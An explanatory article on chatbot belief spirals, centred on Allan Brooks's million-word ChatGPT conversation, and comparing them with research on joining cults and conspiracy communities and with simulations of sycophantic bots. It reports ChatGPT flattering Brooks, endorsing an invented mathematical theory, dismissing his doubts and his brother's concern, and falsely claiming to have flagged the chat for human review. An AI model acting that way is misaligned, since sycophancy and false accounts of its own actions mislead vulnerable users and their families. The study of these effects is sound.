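# Chatbot belief spirals and group-driven belief: what research on leaving suggests for safeguards

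## What belief spirals are, with one chatbot case from start to end

A belief spiral is a process in which a person grows more confident in a false belief because each step of an exchange reinforces the last. The exchange is often with other believers, for example in a conspiracy community, whose members gather, usually online, around the claim that a secret plot explains events, or in a high-control group, which outsiders often call a cult. Since 2025, journalists, psychiatrists and litigants have also described spirals in which the main exchange is between one person and an AI chatbot. Social scientists have spent decades studying how people enter and leave such groups, mostly by asking former members to look back. Research on chatbot spirals is much newer and relies on small or self-selected samples. How much chatbot designers can borrow from the older work depends on how closely the two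 processes resemble each other.

### Allan Brooks, May 2025

Allan Brooks, a recruiter and father of three in Ontario, had used OpenAI's ChatGPT since 2023 for emails, recipes and occasional worries about his dog. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) begins the story on May 6, 2025, when his eight-year-old son asked about pi. Brooks asked ChatGPT for a simple explanation and got an ordinary, correct one. About three weeks and 300 hours later, the conversation ran to more than a million words, as Nolan reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025).

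That transcript makes the case unusually easy to follow. Brooks took his story to The New York Times, which published it that summer. CNN reviewed the chats, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied them in full. Many of the dated quotations appear in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), a court filing in which Brooks accuses OpenAI of designing a harmful product. The complaint presents evidence chosen to support Brooks's case, and its claims about OpenAI's motives are allegations, but its quotations from the chats are specific enough for anyone with the log to check.

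It began when Brooks remarked that existing mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". The exchange grew into a theory in which numbers "emerge" over time instead of staying fixed. ChatGPT named it chronoarithmics and within a week was recommending a paid subscription, which Brooks bought. He wanted proof, and ChatGPT reported simulations that it said worked. ChatGPT then claimed that the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private communications. Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and others. ChatGPT helped draft the warnings and suggested that he add "independent security researcher" to his LinkedIn profile. By then he had named the chatbot Lawrence and was hardly sleeping, according to Gold's CNN report, *They thought they were making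 technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*. He recalled in NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) that he had also come to believe the software was sentient.

Brooks had doubts throughout. Early on he objected that he had not finished high school, and ChatGPT answered that this gave him a unique perspective. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy". In the early hours of May 13 he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only inside the conversation, and it assured him that it was not. According to the complaint, he asked for a reality check more than fifty times. This is residual doubt, a reservation that a believer keeps while still taking part. Brooks could not resolve his because he kept raising it with ChatGPT, the source of the claim. On May 19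 he wrote that his brother suspected mania. ChatGPT replied that his brother had not been there for the whole process, and it cited Brooks's own requests for verification as evidence that he was sane.

Accounts differ on how the agencies' silence affected Brooks. He told NPR that it started to make him less certain. According to the complaint, it first made him more fearful, while ChatGPT's messages attributed the silence to the seriousness of the discovery and called surveillance by a security agency "now probable". Both reactions could have occurred within the same few days. The accounts agree that Brooks then described the discovery to Gemini, Google's rival chatbot, which put the chance of its being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". This was an outside check, meaning a test of the belief by a person, source or system that the spiral has not shaped. When he took the answer back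 to ChatGPT, its replies at first supported the story, but after several tries it acknowledged having reinforced "a narrative that felt airtight".

ChatGPT's messages were no more reliable after the concession than before it. It repeatedly wrote that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI, which it had no means of doing. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but Nolan reports that he found the messages so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT could now do this. When Brooks himself emailed OpenAI's support staff, he got mostly generic answers, some about personalization settings, before one agent acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

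Adler also ran the chats through classifiers, programs that label text automatically, which OpenAI had developed and released. Futurism reported that they marked more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent as affirming his uniqueness. Those figures come from a single conversation with some 200 messages from ChatGPT, and Adler notes on his chart that the rate varied between conversations, so they do not describe the whole million words.

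OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the product responds to people in distress. Brooks sued the company in November 2025. A February 2026 document from the Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, lists his suit with several others in one coordinated proceeding.

### Spirals, conspiracy beliefs, delusions and high-control groups

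Brooks went through a chatbot spiral, a belief spiral in which the main exchange is between one person and a chatbot. In a group-driven spiral, other believers do most of the reinforcing. Both terms describe how confidence grows, not whether the person is ill. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, the researcher Jared Moore names some hallmarks of chatbot spirals: the chatbot encourages grandeur and uses affectionate language, and the person believes it is sentient. Brooks's case included grandeur, a belief that the chatbot was sentient, and a good deal of warmth.

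A conspiracy belief is the belief that people acting together in secret are behind some event. Millions of people hold at least one, usually while living ordinary lives, and they can find many others who agree. Such beliefs are occasionally true. In the summer of 1972, people who suspected that Richard Nixon's White House was hiding its links to the Watergate burglary held a conspiracy belief that was correct. A person can also form a conspiracy belief without a spiral, for example by reading a newspaper.

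The DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that such a definition cannot cleanly separate delusions from superstition, religious experience or conspiratorial thinking. In practice, clinicians look beyond the content of a belief to how firmly the person holds it, how much of the day it fills, and how much distress or impairment comes with it. In an early case, published by a physician in 1810, James Tilly Matthews believed that a machine called the "air loom" was influencing him, a belief that no community shared.

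Brooks only partly fits the clinical definition of a delusion. He was convinced, preoccupied and distressed, and his brother's disbelief did not change his mind. But the DSM describes a delusion as a fixed belief, and Brooks kept testing his idea and gave it up after getting a contrary answer from a source he was willing to consult. He said he had no history of mental illness.

A high-control group regulates its members' information, relationships and conduct and makes leaving difficult. At Jonestown, the Guyana settlement of Jim Jones's Peoples Temple, leaders held members' passports and censored their letters. The term describes how a group treats its members, whatever its doctrine. A group could impose the same controls around a true belief, and many conspiracy communities impose none, since a member can leave by closing a browser tab. Brooks could also have closed his tab at any time,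 and no one would have punished him, so neither confinement nor the threat of punishment explains why he stayed for three weeks.

### How a chatbot arrives at a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text. For each reply, the software gives the model a context made up of the conversation so far, any stored memories, and the company's standing instructions. The model calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the context, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Some products also let the model search the web or run code, but the basic procedure doesn't mark which earlier statements anyone has verified.

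This partly explains why Brooks's fifty reality checks failed. By mid-May his chat's context held days of messages that treated chronoarithmics as real, so another such message was a likely continuation. Gemini's context contained only his description. Although one case can't settle the point, the fresh context probably mattered more than the brand, since members of the support group Brooks helped to found also told NPR about unsettling encounters with Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

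Memory across conversations extends the context further. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats. The change itself could look like evidence for a user's belief. James, a technology worker in upstate New York, came to believe that ChatGPT was a trapped digital god. He told CNN he was shocked when it recalled earlier chats without prompting. That was when he decided he had to get it out, and he later spent nearly $1,000 on a computer to house it. In CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, Micky Small, a Los Angeles writer whom ChatGPT sent to meet a soulmate who did not exist, says "a huge amount of us" began to spiral when the memory change arrived. She may be right, but OpenAI was also dealing with a second problem that month, and recollections of timing cannot separate the effects of the two.

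The second problem was sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It can arise unintentionally. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further on people's ratings or comparisons of replies, which makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT professor, described the aim to CNN as responses "that people judge to be good". If people tend to rate replies that agree with them more highly, this training also teaches the model to agree. In the April update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to the company, as quoted in the complaint, this weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

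OpenAI withdrew that update before the end of April, and Brooks asked about pi in May, so the faulty update cannot fully explain what happened to him. The complaint alleges that OpenAI made the product sycophantic on purpose to keep people using it. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, made a similar claim to CBS News about chatbots in general. OpenAI said it had not caught the problem before launch. By OpenAI's own figures, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent with GPT-5, released in August 2025.

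### The argument over "AI psychosis"

Journalists usually call cases like these "AI psychosis". The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* uses the term for new or deepening delusions associated with heavy chatbot use, and states that it is not a clinical diagnosis. TIME reports that no clear treatment protocols exist.

Nielsen and Osler, who work in the philosophy of psychiatry, set out detailed objections to the label. It is too broad. One published definition covers any psychiatric symptom that begins or worsens after intense chatbot use, so a person with an anxiety disorder who slept badly after a week of chatting would count as psychotic. It also groups cases by what the delusion is about, which is a poor guide to treatment because the same delusion, such as the conviction that the neighbours are spying, can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's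 disease. Delusions about machines are also not new, as Matthews and his air loom show.

Nielsen and Osler's sharpest objection is that "AI-induced psychosis" makes about as much sense as "job loss psychosis", because mental illness rarely has one cause. Psychiatrists at Columbia University similarly told Columbia Magazine that they have no reason to think chatbot use alone can cause psychosis, and that they suspect the reported cases involve people already close to serious illness. Cases like Brooks's, with no known history of mental illness, do not refute this, since a vulnerability can go unnoticed until something brings it out. Nielsen and Osler also make a weaker supporting argument, that if chatbots could induce psychosis from scratch, such widely used products should have produced far more cases. But this works only if somebody has counted the cases, and they say themselves that no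 systematic research exists.

They do see a use for the phrase. It is alarming, and alarm puts pressure on companies that regulators have mostly left alone.

Many of the people affected say "spiral" instead, though Brooks himself says "AI psychosis". Dupré reported in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* that the support group calls the crises "spirals" and those who have had one "spiralers". Small also prefers "spiral". CBS News doesn't give her reason, but stigma is a plausible one. Nielsen and Osler warn that people who fear the label "psychotic" may hide what is happening from the friends and doctors best placed to notice it. Small says that as a moderator she helps members "feel like they're not crazy".

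### What exit can mean

Getting out of a cult or a chatbot spiral involves at least three changes: stopping contact with the group or chatbot, giving up the belief, and rebuilding a life afterwards. These may not happen together or in that order.

After Brooks gave up the belief, he still wrote to ChatGPT at length, demanding that it report itself to OpenAI. Recovering took much longer than giving up the belief. He told NPR of suicidal thoughts, shame and embarrassment, and he went into therapy. Months later he still said "we" when describing to CNN what he and Lawrence had done.

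Other people stop using the chatbot but keep the belief. Brooks told Dupré that the support group sees some who "don't need ChatGPT anymore" because they find their delusion in everything. *You're Not Crazy*, a case report by psychiatrists in San Francisco, describes the reverse in a 26-year-old woman whose delusions resolved fully in hospital with medication. After her discharge she went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and asked it for therapy. In Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis*, a survivor writes that sleep and medication ended the episode quickly. The survivor later took make-up exams and had nightmares, and computer glitches brought back the old fear of living in a simulation.

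In groups, too, belief and membership can end at different times. A member may stop believing but stay because their family is in the group, while another may leave after a quarrel with the leader and still believe the doctrine for years. This difference affects how to judge whether a chatbot safeguard has worked, because a limit on session length can reduce contact without changing the belief. A drop in hours of use is therefore poor evidence that anyone has changed their mind.

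## How people enter conspiracy communities and high-control groups, and why most do not

*Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965), sociology's best-known account of conversion, is about a group that had 21 American converts in mid-1963. They followed a Korean who called himself the Lord of the Second Advent, and they expected God to restore the Garden of Eden on earth by 1967. Most lived in shared houses and flats, paid their wages into a common fund and spent their free time recruiting. Lofland and Stark disguised the group's name, but later sociologists identified it as Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church, whose members newspapers came to call Moonies. The study drew on more than a year of taking part in the group's life, and on interviews with converts, their families and people who had shown interest but gone no further.

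### Lofland and Stark's seven conditions

In Lofland and Stark's model, each condition rules out more people, and only a person who meets all seven becomes a "total convert."

Three conditions narrow the pool of possible converts before they meet the group. First, the person feels a lasting tension between the life they have and the life they want. A convert named Elmer, for example, hoped to be an inventor and a man of learning, but he had failed at college twice and could barely speak above a whisper. Second, the person sees such troubles in religious terms. One former soldier moved between the group's headquarters and a psychiatric ward, never decided which had the right account of his problems, and never converted. Third, ordinary churches have disappointed the person, who has started searching elsewhere.

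The remaining conditions concern the encounter with the group, which comes at a turning point, such as a move, a business failure or the end of school, when old obligations have loosened. The newcomer then grows fond of a member, often while still finding the doctrine strange. Lofland and Stark describe the final step as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". The newcomer must also have no close friends or relatives nearby who object. One convert, a German immigrant, was close to his mother but told her about his new faith only months after he had settled into it.

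Those six conditions lead a person to say they believe, and the seventh, daily contact with committed members, leads them to reorganize their life around the belief. Several of the first American converts professed the doctrine for many months but did little about it until the group's missionary moved in with two of them, a short walk from two of the others.

Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of the 21 converts, and all 15 fit the model. This is limited support for the model, because they had built it from the same people. They also conceded that many Americans live with worse tensions and never convert.

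### Friends first, doctrine later

A proper test of the model needed a different group. In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) studied Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement whose members chanted to a sacred scroll and mostly went on living in their own homes. Snow took part as a nominal convert for a year and a half, and they also drew a random sample of 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper.

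The testimonies are weaker evidence for the model than they first seemed. Members recalled an average of three personal problems each from before they joined, but some of these problems were common among people in general. Trouble in relationships was mentioned by 48 percent of members, and in a 1957 survey about 41 percent of American adults had reported problems in their marriages alone. Some members also said they discovered their earlier misery only after joining. One young man had thought he was "pretty cool" until chanting taught him that he had been "a total loser". Converts learn a new way of telling their life stories, and researchers who ask about the past hear the new version. The same problem affects accounts of turning points and religious searching, and most later research that asks believers or former believers how they became involved.

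Only two of the seven conditions had good support: affection for a member and intensive contact with the group. Of the 330 testimonies with enough detail, 82 percent described recruitment by a friend or relative. Fewer than a quarter showed a religious outlook on problems before joining. *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) compared ten case studies of different groups and singled out the same two conditions. Lofland had once called the model's application "universal", but by 1978, according to an encyclopedia entry by Breschel, he maintained that he had only meant to show how one might build a model for a particular movement.

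Recruiters' success rates also suggest that personal ties matter. Stark and Bainbridge studied Mormon missionaries in 1980, and a blog post titled *Networks and Religion* (2014) summarizes their figures. Knocking on doors succeeded about once in a thousand attempts, referrals 7 or 8 percent of the time, and meetings with missionaries in the home of a Mormon friend or relative close to 50 percent of the time. People who agree to such a meeting have usually shown some interest already, so friendship can't explain the whole gap. Still, the church's magazine advised members to make friends first and to play down religion at that stage.

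Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980), in *Social Networks and Social Movements*, compared recruitment across a range of movements and found that almost all of the groups had recruited more than half their members through friends and family. The exception was Hare Krishna, which required members to cut their outside ties and so had to approach strangers in public places. Isolation therefore hurts the group as well as the member, because a member who has dropped every friend has nobody left to bring in. Everton, in *Networks and Religion*, a journal review with the same title as the blog post, treats recruitment through social ties as close to a law of social science.

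Most converts have a friend in the group, but that doesn't mean most friends of members convert. To find out what share do, a researcher must also count the friends who decline to join.

### Barker's workshops, and who went home

Around 1979, the Unification Church in Britain invited prospective members to residential workshops, beginning with a two-day one. The British sociologist Eileen Barker collected questionnaires from 224 members, 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend, according to BRIN, a database of British religious statistics. She could therefore compare people who joined with people who attended workshops but did not join.

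At the workshops, hosts never left guests alone and praised them constantly. Barker was told in Liverpool that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". Even so, few guests stayed. According to The Spectator (1984), which reviewed her book, 10 percent of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4 percent were full-time members two years later.

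The hundred had already met a member, listened and agreed to give up a weekend, which most people approached in the street would not do. Lasting members therefore made up far less than 4 percent of everyone the church contacted.

### Was it brainwashing?

In the 1970s many parents and some psychologists explained conversions like these as brainwashing. The word had entered English around 1950 as a description of Chinese Communist indoctrination. Applied to religious groups, it usually implied that recruiters had techniques that could override almost anyone's judgment, and that members could not then leave without outside help.

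Barker's figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that recruitment techniques work on anybody. Everyone at a workshop got the lectures, the company and the compliments, but nine in ten did not join. Individual differences, circumstances and the friendships guests happened to form must therefore have mattered a good deal. More than half of those who did join left within two years, which counts against the idea that members could not leave, although Barker's figures do not show how each person left.

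Whether recruiters override judgment is harder to settle, because it depends on what counts as overriding. Snow and Phillips found little evidence that most conversions of the period were involuntary. Yet Lofland and Stark had watched recruiters pose as fellow seekers at religious retreats. They also describe a woman who moved into the communal house without being forced, but only after 11 months of "subtle and not-so-subtle pressures". A person can agree to each step without force and still lack the information that would have led them to refuse.

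Defenders of a theory of coercive influence reasonably reply to Barker that a method can be coercive without working on everyone. Most people ignore a fraudulent letter, but the few who send money have still been cheated. Ten percent is also a large share of people to win over to a new way of life through a process that starts with a weekend. In the 1990s, the American sociologist Benjamin Zablocki restated brainwashing as a theory about how groups keep members. On this view, the group's most important influence comes after people join, when it makes the thought of leaving feel unbearable. The low joining rate is then irrelevant to the theory, and the people to study are the four in a hundred who stayed.

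This version is more plausible, but Barker's percentages can neither refute nor support it, since people also stay in groups because they like them. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing similar members of groups that made leaving hard and groups that did not. An older finding also complicates the idea of techniques acting on a passive victim. Edgar Schein studied coercive persuasion among prisoners, who could not leave. As Lofland and Stark note, he found that the strongest influence was a prisoner's identification with a cellmate who had already reformed, so much of the persuasion depended on a personal bond.

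### What draws people to conspiracy communities

Few conspiracy communities hold workshops, and in most a newcomer can read for months without speaking to anyone, so psychologists have paid more attention to why the ideas appeal. *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka, 2017) proposes that people turn to conspiracy theories for epistemic, existential and social reasons. The epistemic motive is the wish to understand. The official account of a shocking event is often incomplete, and a hidden plot can seem to connect the loose facts. The existential motive is the wish to feel safe and in control. A danger with known culprits can seem like one that somebody can at least resist. The social motive is the wish to think well of oneself and one's group. Believers can satisfy it by blaming others for a defeat or by seeing themselves as the few who understand what is happening.

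Douglas and her colleagues doubted that conspiracy theories meet the needs that draw people to them. A person who turns to one because they feel powerless may end up feeling more powerless. Nearly everybody wants certainty, safety and self-respect, but most people don't join a conspiracy community to get them. The framework doesn't explain why, a gap much like the one in Lofland and Stark's first condition.

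Reddit, a website made up of thousands of topic-based forums, lets researchers read what people wrote before they joined a conspiracy community instead of relying on their memories. Klein and colleagues studied users who later posted in r/conspiracy, the best-known forum of its kind, and found that they already differed from other users in their language and in the forums they frequented. Phadke, Samory and Mitra (2020), in *What Makes People Join Conspiracy Communities?*, extended the approach to 56 conspiracy forums and to users' social contacts. They matched 30,325 people who later posted in one of these forums with 29,098 who never did but who had started on Reddit in the same month, posted about as much and frequented similar forums. They then examined the six months before each person joined.

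Direct exchanges with existing members predicted joining better than any other factor measured. Each standard-deviation increase in the share of a user's conversations made up of such exchanges was associated with almost five times the odds of being a future joiner. Future joiners also tended to receive more replies from members than they sent, which could reflect recruitment, though the data cannot show intent. Negative language was also a strong predictor. Anxious language was a weak predictor and angry language did not predict joining, so these results give only modest support to the existential motive.

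Rejection elsewhere had some influence. Other users had downvoted more of the future joiners' posts, and moderators had removed more of them. Phadke and colleagues warn that heavy-handed moderation may push people towards the fringe. That could be right, but users whose views are already hardening will probably both attract more downvotes and seek out people who agree with them. Matching users on earlier behavior reduces this problem but does not remove it, and the same doubt applies to the finding about contact with members. Joining was also measured by posting in a forum, and people post for reasons other than belief.

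With all these predictors, the statistical model correctly classified 73 percent of users in a sample where about half went on to join. Joiners are much rarer among ordinary users, so most people with the risk factors do not join. If one user in a hundred joined, a model with the same error rates would wrongly flag about 35 people for every joiner it caught.

People who do enter these communities often leave quickly. Perry and DeDeo (2021), in *The Cognitive Science of Extremist Ideologies Online*, followed 39,838 newcomers to a forum for the Red Pill, a sexist ideology whose followers believe in a conspiracy against masculine values. They classed 87 percent of them as "tourists", who typically made a few posts and left. The other 13 percent wrote most of the forum's content.

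The largest share of these "residents" began with self-help topics, such as exercise or giving up pornography. Those who later took up the forum's theories about male status stayed for a median of 18.5 months, compared with 7.9 months for all people who began with self-help. Part of this difference arises because people have to stay a while to have time to change topics. But people who moved from status theories to self-help stayed hardly longer than others who had started with the theories. This suggests that the theories helped keep people on the forum. The pattern also resembles the one in Lofland and Stark's group, where people came for something other than the doctrine and came to believe it later.

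### What relatives of QAnon believers saw

Forum data include illness, marriage or churchgoing only when somebody mentions them, but relatives can fill in some of these details. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (Doan, Russo and De Francisci Morales, 2026) analyzed 12,747 posts from r/QAnonCasualties, a support forum for people close to followers of QAnon, the American movement built on the claim that a secret ring of child abusers controls the government. Software grouped the sentences by topic, and a language model and the researchers then picked out the topics that described the believer. The researchers sorted 50 recurring traits by whether they came before the change, set it off or followed it.

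Conservative political identity was the most common background trait, appearing in 1,489 of the accounts. The COVID-19 lockdowns were the most common trigger, appearing in 2,402 accounts, followed by religious influence. In another 1,714 accounts, the researchers found no clear trigger. They also derived six typical profiles. In one, a health crisis leads a person to distrust doctors and then everyone else. In another, a person follows video recommendations into more and more extreme material. In a third, a person reads the news as biblical prophecy. About half the believers fit more than one profile.

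Such accounts are useful descriptions but much weaker evidence of causes. Hundreds of millions of people lived through lockdowns and never took up QAnon, and the study has no comparison group of relatives who stayed out of it. Even the most common background trait appears in fewer than one account in eight. The narrators were hurt and often angry, and were explaining the change after it happened. They may have been as inclined to find a turning point as the Buddhist converts were.

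Damage to relationships and adoption of QAnon's central doctrines, two possible signs of going deeper, appeared together in only about a third of the accounts. Some narrators may have left one of them out, but the finding is also consistent with people adopting much of the doctrine while staying on good enough terms with others, or badly damaging their family relationships while adopting fairly little of it.

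### What protects people, and what only looks protective

A trait can be more common among people who stay out of a group even if it did not keep any of them out. Calling it a protective factor requires some reason to think that adding or removing it would change whether people join.

Close ties outside the group are the most intuitive explanation for why most people stay out, and one of Lofland and Stark's cases shows how such ties might keep someone from joining. A newly married student had begun to accept the doctrine and brought his wife to meetings, where she was visibly uncomfortable. One evening he rushed in just before prayers and announced in tears that he was finished with the group, though he still thought its message was probably true. His marriage had stopped him from joining, and he lost the belief only months later.

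Snow and Phillips found that outside ties gave no such protection in Nichiren Shoshu. Most members joined through those ties, and many got along better with family and colleagues afterwards. The two findings are compatible because a communal group that asks for all of a person's time competes with a spouse, while a movement that meets a few evenings a week may not, especially if the public thinks it respectable. A friend who is already a member, or who is also searching, is no obstacle either. Outside ties seem to protect a person when they are with someone who knows what is going on and disagrees, and whom the person is unwilling to lose.

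Disagreement from family can strengthen the belief it challenges. A newly converted soldier in Oklahoma wrote to his family about his faith, and his mother wrote back calling him a fanatic. He was deeply hurt, then decided he now understood a little of the rejection Christ had suffered. The group had taught him to see opposition from home as confirmation that he was on the right path.

The evidence that competing commitments, such as a job, a course or another club, keep people from joining is weaker. The idea is plausible because a person with a full week has less time for daily contact with a group. Everton cites research which found that voluntary organizations lose members at the edge faster, partly because other groups compete for those members' time, but this concerns people who had already joined. The main evidence on entry is that some converts describe losing work or interrupting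 their studies before they joined. In the Nichiren Shoshu testimonies, 16 percent mentioned unemployment or a lost job, and 11 percent mentioned dropping out of school. But young adults often change jobs and leave courses, and nobody collected the same information from similar people who stayed out, so for now a busy life is only a correlate of not joining.

Analytic thinking has been studied far more, mostly in relation to conspiracy beliefs. Yelbuz, Madan and Alper (2022), in *Reflective Thinking Predicts Lower Conspiracy Beliefs*, pooled the available studies and found a correlation of about −0.19. People who reason more reflectively believe fewer conspiracy theories on average, but reflection accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in belief between people. The correlation also doesn't show whether reflection prevents the beliefs or whether something else, such as education,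 makes people both more reflective and less likely to hold them.

Experiments can better test whether analytic thinking reduces conspiracy belief, because the researcher changes the thinking first and measures the belief afterwards. *The Efficacy of Interventions in Reducing Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (O'Mahony et al., 2023) reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants. Most of the interventions failed to change conspiracy beliefs. Those that taught critical thinking or encouraged an analytical frame of mind did best. This is reasonable evidence that analytic thinking gives some protection, but the studies measured how far people agreed with statements in a questionnaire, not whether they would join a community of believers and stay.

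The evidence for advance warning is similar. Psychologists call this method inoculation. They tell people that someone may try to mislead them, show them a weakened version of the argument and explain what is wrong with it. Timing appears to matter. Jolley and Douglas (2017), in *Prevention Is Better Than Cure*, gave participants conspiracy theories about vaccines along with arguments against them. Counterarguments given before the theories raised participants' willingness to vaccinate an imaginary child, but those given afterward did not.

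A useful warning about high-control groups would probably focus more on how they recruit than on what they teach, since newcomers tend to make friends in the group while they still find its doctrine odd. A student who has heard that recruiters sometimes pose as fellow seekers has a reason to ask a new friend which organization is hosting a weekend event. It is unproven whether such warnings keep people from joining, because the experiments measured only attitudes and intentions.

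### How often conspiracy beliefs change

Surveys that question the same people repeatedly suggest that people take up conspiracy beliefs less often than all the attention to entry might imply. *People Do Change Their Beliefs About Conspiracy Theories, But Not Often* (Williams et al., 2024) asked about 500 Australians and New Zealanders about ten conspiracy theories every month for six months in 2021, during the pandemic. Most people gave much the same answers each time.

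Half a year is short, and a sample of 500 will contain few people in the middle of a dramatic conversion. A general survey is likely to miss the cases that relatives describe on r/QAnonCasualties. Still, if most people's beliefs barely move over several months, a trial of a safeguard in the general public could show no one getting worse even if the safeguard did nothing. A useful trial would need people who are already in contact with believers, and a comparison group without the safeguard.

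## How a conversation with a chatbot can strengthen a false belief

Most people's conspiracy beliefs barely change over six months, but Allan Brooks went from asking ChatGPT about pi to warning security agencies in about three weeks. He had no recruiter or fellow believers. The conversation may have strengthened his belief step by step, or he may already have been becoming deluded and the chatbot only gave the delusion its subject. Simulations can test whether the first explanation is possible, and chat logs can show whether real conversations fit it.

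### A rational user and an agreeable bot

Even a person who makes no reasoning errors can spiral into a false belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. In the paper's example, she wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and she starts out thinking the two equally likely. In the simulated world, vaccines are safe.

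Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices a view. She chooses it in proportion to her confidence, so if she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70 percent of rounds.
2. The bot privately looks up two pieces of evidence, such as two of the day's news reports.
3. The bot mentions one of them. An impartial bot picks at random and reports accurately. A sycophantic bot gives whatever answer will most strengthen the view she has just voiced, and it may make the evidence up.
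4. The user revises her belief, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

Nothing in the sycophantic bot's rule favors the false view. It backs whatever she said last.

The evidence is informative but noisy. Each report would point to danger with probability 3/5 if vaccines were dangerous, but does so with probability 2/5 because they are safe. An alarming report is therefore 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the user's odds of danger by 1.5. She starts at even odds, or 50 percent, and rises to 60 percent after one alarming report and 69 percent after a second. A reassuring report divides the odds by 1.5, so it cancels one alarming report. After 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones, her odds are about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99 percent sure of the false claim that vaccines are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic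 spiral because a person that confident might act on the belief, for instance by canceling a vaccination appointment.

They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial bot, catastrophic spirals were very rare. Three in five reports point to the truth, so by the arithmetic above, fewer than one user in a hundred would ever see alarming reports outnumber the others by 12 through bad luck. With a bot that was sycophantic in every reply, half the users ended up certain of the falsehood. Even a bot that was sycophantic in a tenth of its replies caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one.

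Some of that damage comes from invented evidence, whether or not it pleases the user. To measure this effect separately, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made up evidence at random. It caused spirals too, but fewer at every level, because its inventions had no connection with what the user had just said.

### Why telling only the truth is not enough

A bot that never makes things up can still strengthen a false belief by choosing which true evidence to report. In each round the bot has two true reports, each with a 3/5 chance of being reassuring, so both are reassuring in 36 percent of rounds (3/5 × 3/5). In the other 64 percent, at least one report points to danger, and the bot will mention it if the user has just said that vaccines are dangerous. An impartial bot would give her an alarming report only 40 percent of the time.

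The 64 percent applies only when she voices the false view. When she says that vaccines are safe, the same bot looks for reassuring reports and gives her an alarming one in 16 percent of rounds. A user at 50 percent voices each view half the time, so she hears alarming reports in 40 percent of rounds overall, the same as from an impartial bot. The chance of an alarming report rises with her confidence in the false view, *p*, and equals 0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*). It passes one half when *p* is about 0.71. Above that level, the average reply pushes her further from the truth, although every reply is accurate. Starting from even odds, she passes that level once she has received three more alarming reports than reassuring ones.

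In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) build on this work with a model that also has a critical threshold. In the model, a user's opinion can settle into either of two stable states, one of them delusional.

In the simulations, the truthful bot caused fewer spirals than the one that could fabricate information, but spirals still became more common as the truthful bot became more sycophantic.

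People respond to selected truths in much the same way, at least in a number game. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to find the rule behind sets of three numbers, beginning with 2-4-6. All three numbers had to be even, but a player might well guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, players stated a guess, rated their confidence in it and received another set from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. With no special instructions, the chatbot tended to offer sets that fit the player's guess, such as 8-10-12. These sets also obeyed the true rule, so the chatbot gave no false information.

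Only 5.9 percent of these players found the rule. When the chatbot drew from a list of random even numbers, 29.5 percent did. On a 100-point scale, confidence rose by 5 points with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 57 points with the random list, which kept producing sets that contradicted the players' guesses. More players in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating, but too few to explain the gap. The game took about five minutes and players had no stake in the answer, so it cannot show how far the same process would move a belief that someone cares about.

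### Users who know about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the bot may be flattering her but doesn't know at first how sycophantic it is. As the conversation goes on, she works out both how far to trust the bot and what to believe about vaccines. She did much better than the trusting user, but a bot that was sycophantic in 10 to 50 percent of its replies still caused more spirals than an impartial one. The risk fell again above about 60 percent, because replies that nearly always match her opinions reveal the bot's sycophancy. Reducing a bot's sycophancy from extreme to moderate could therefore make it more dangerous for a wary user.

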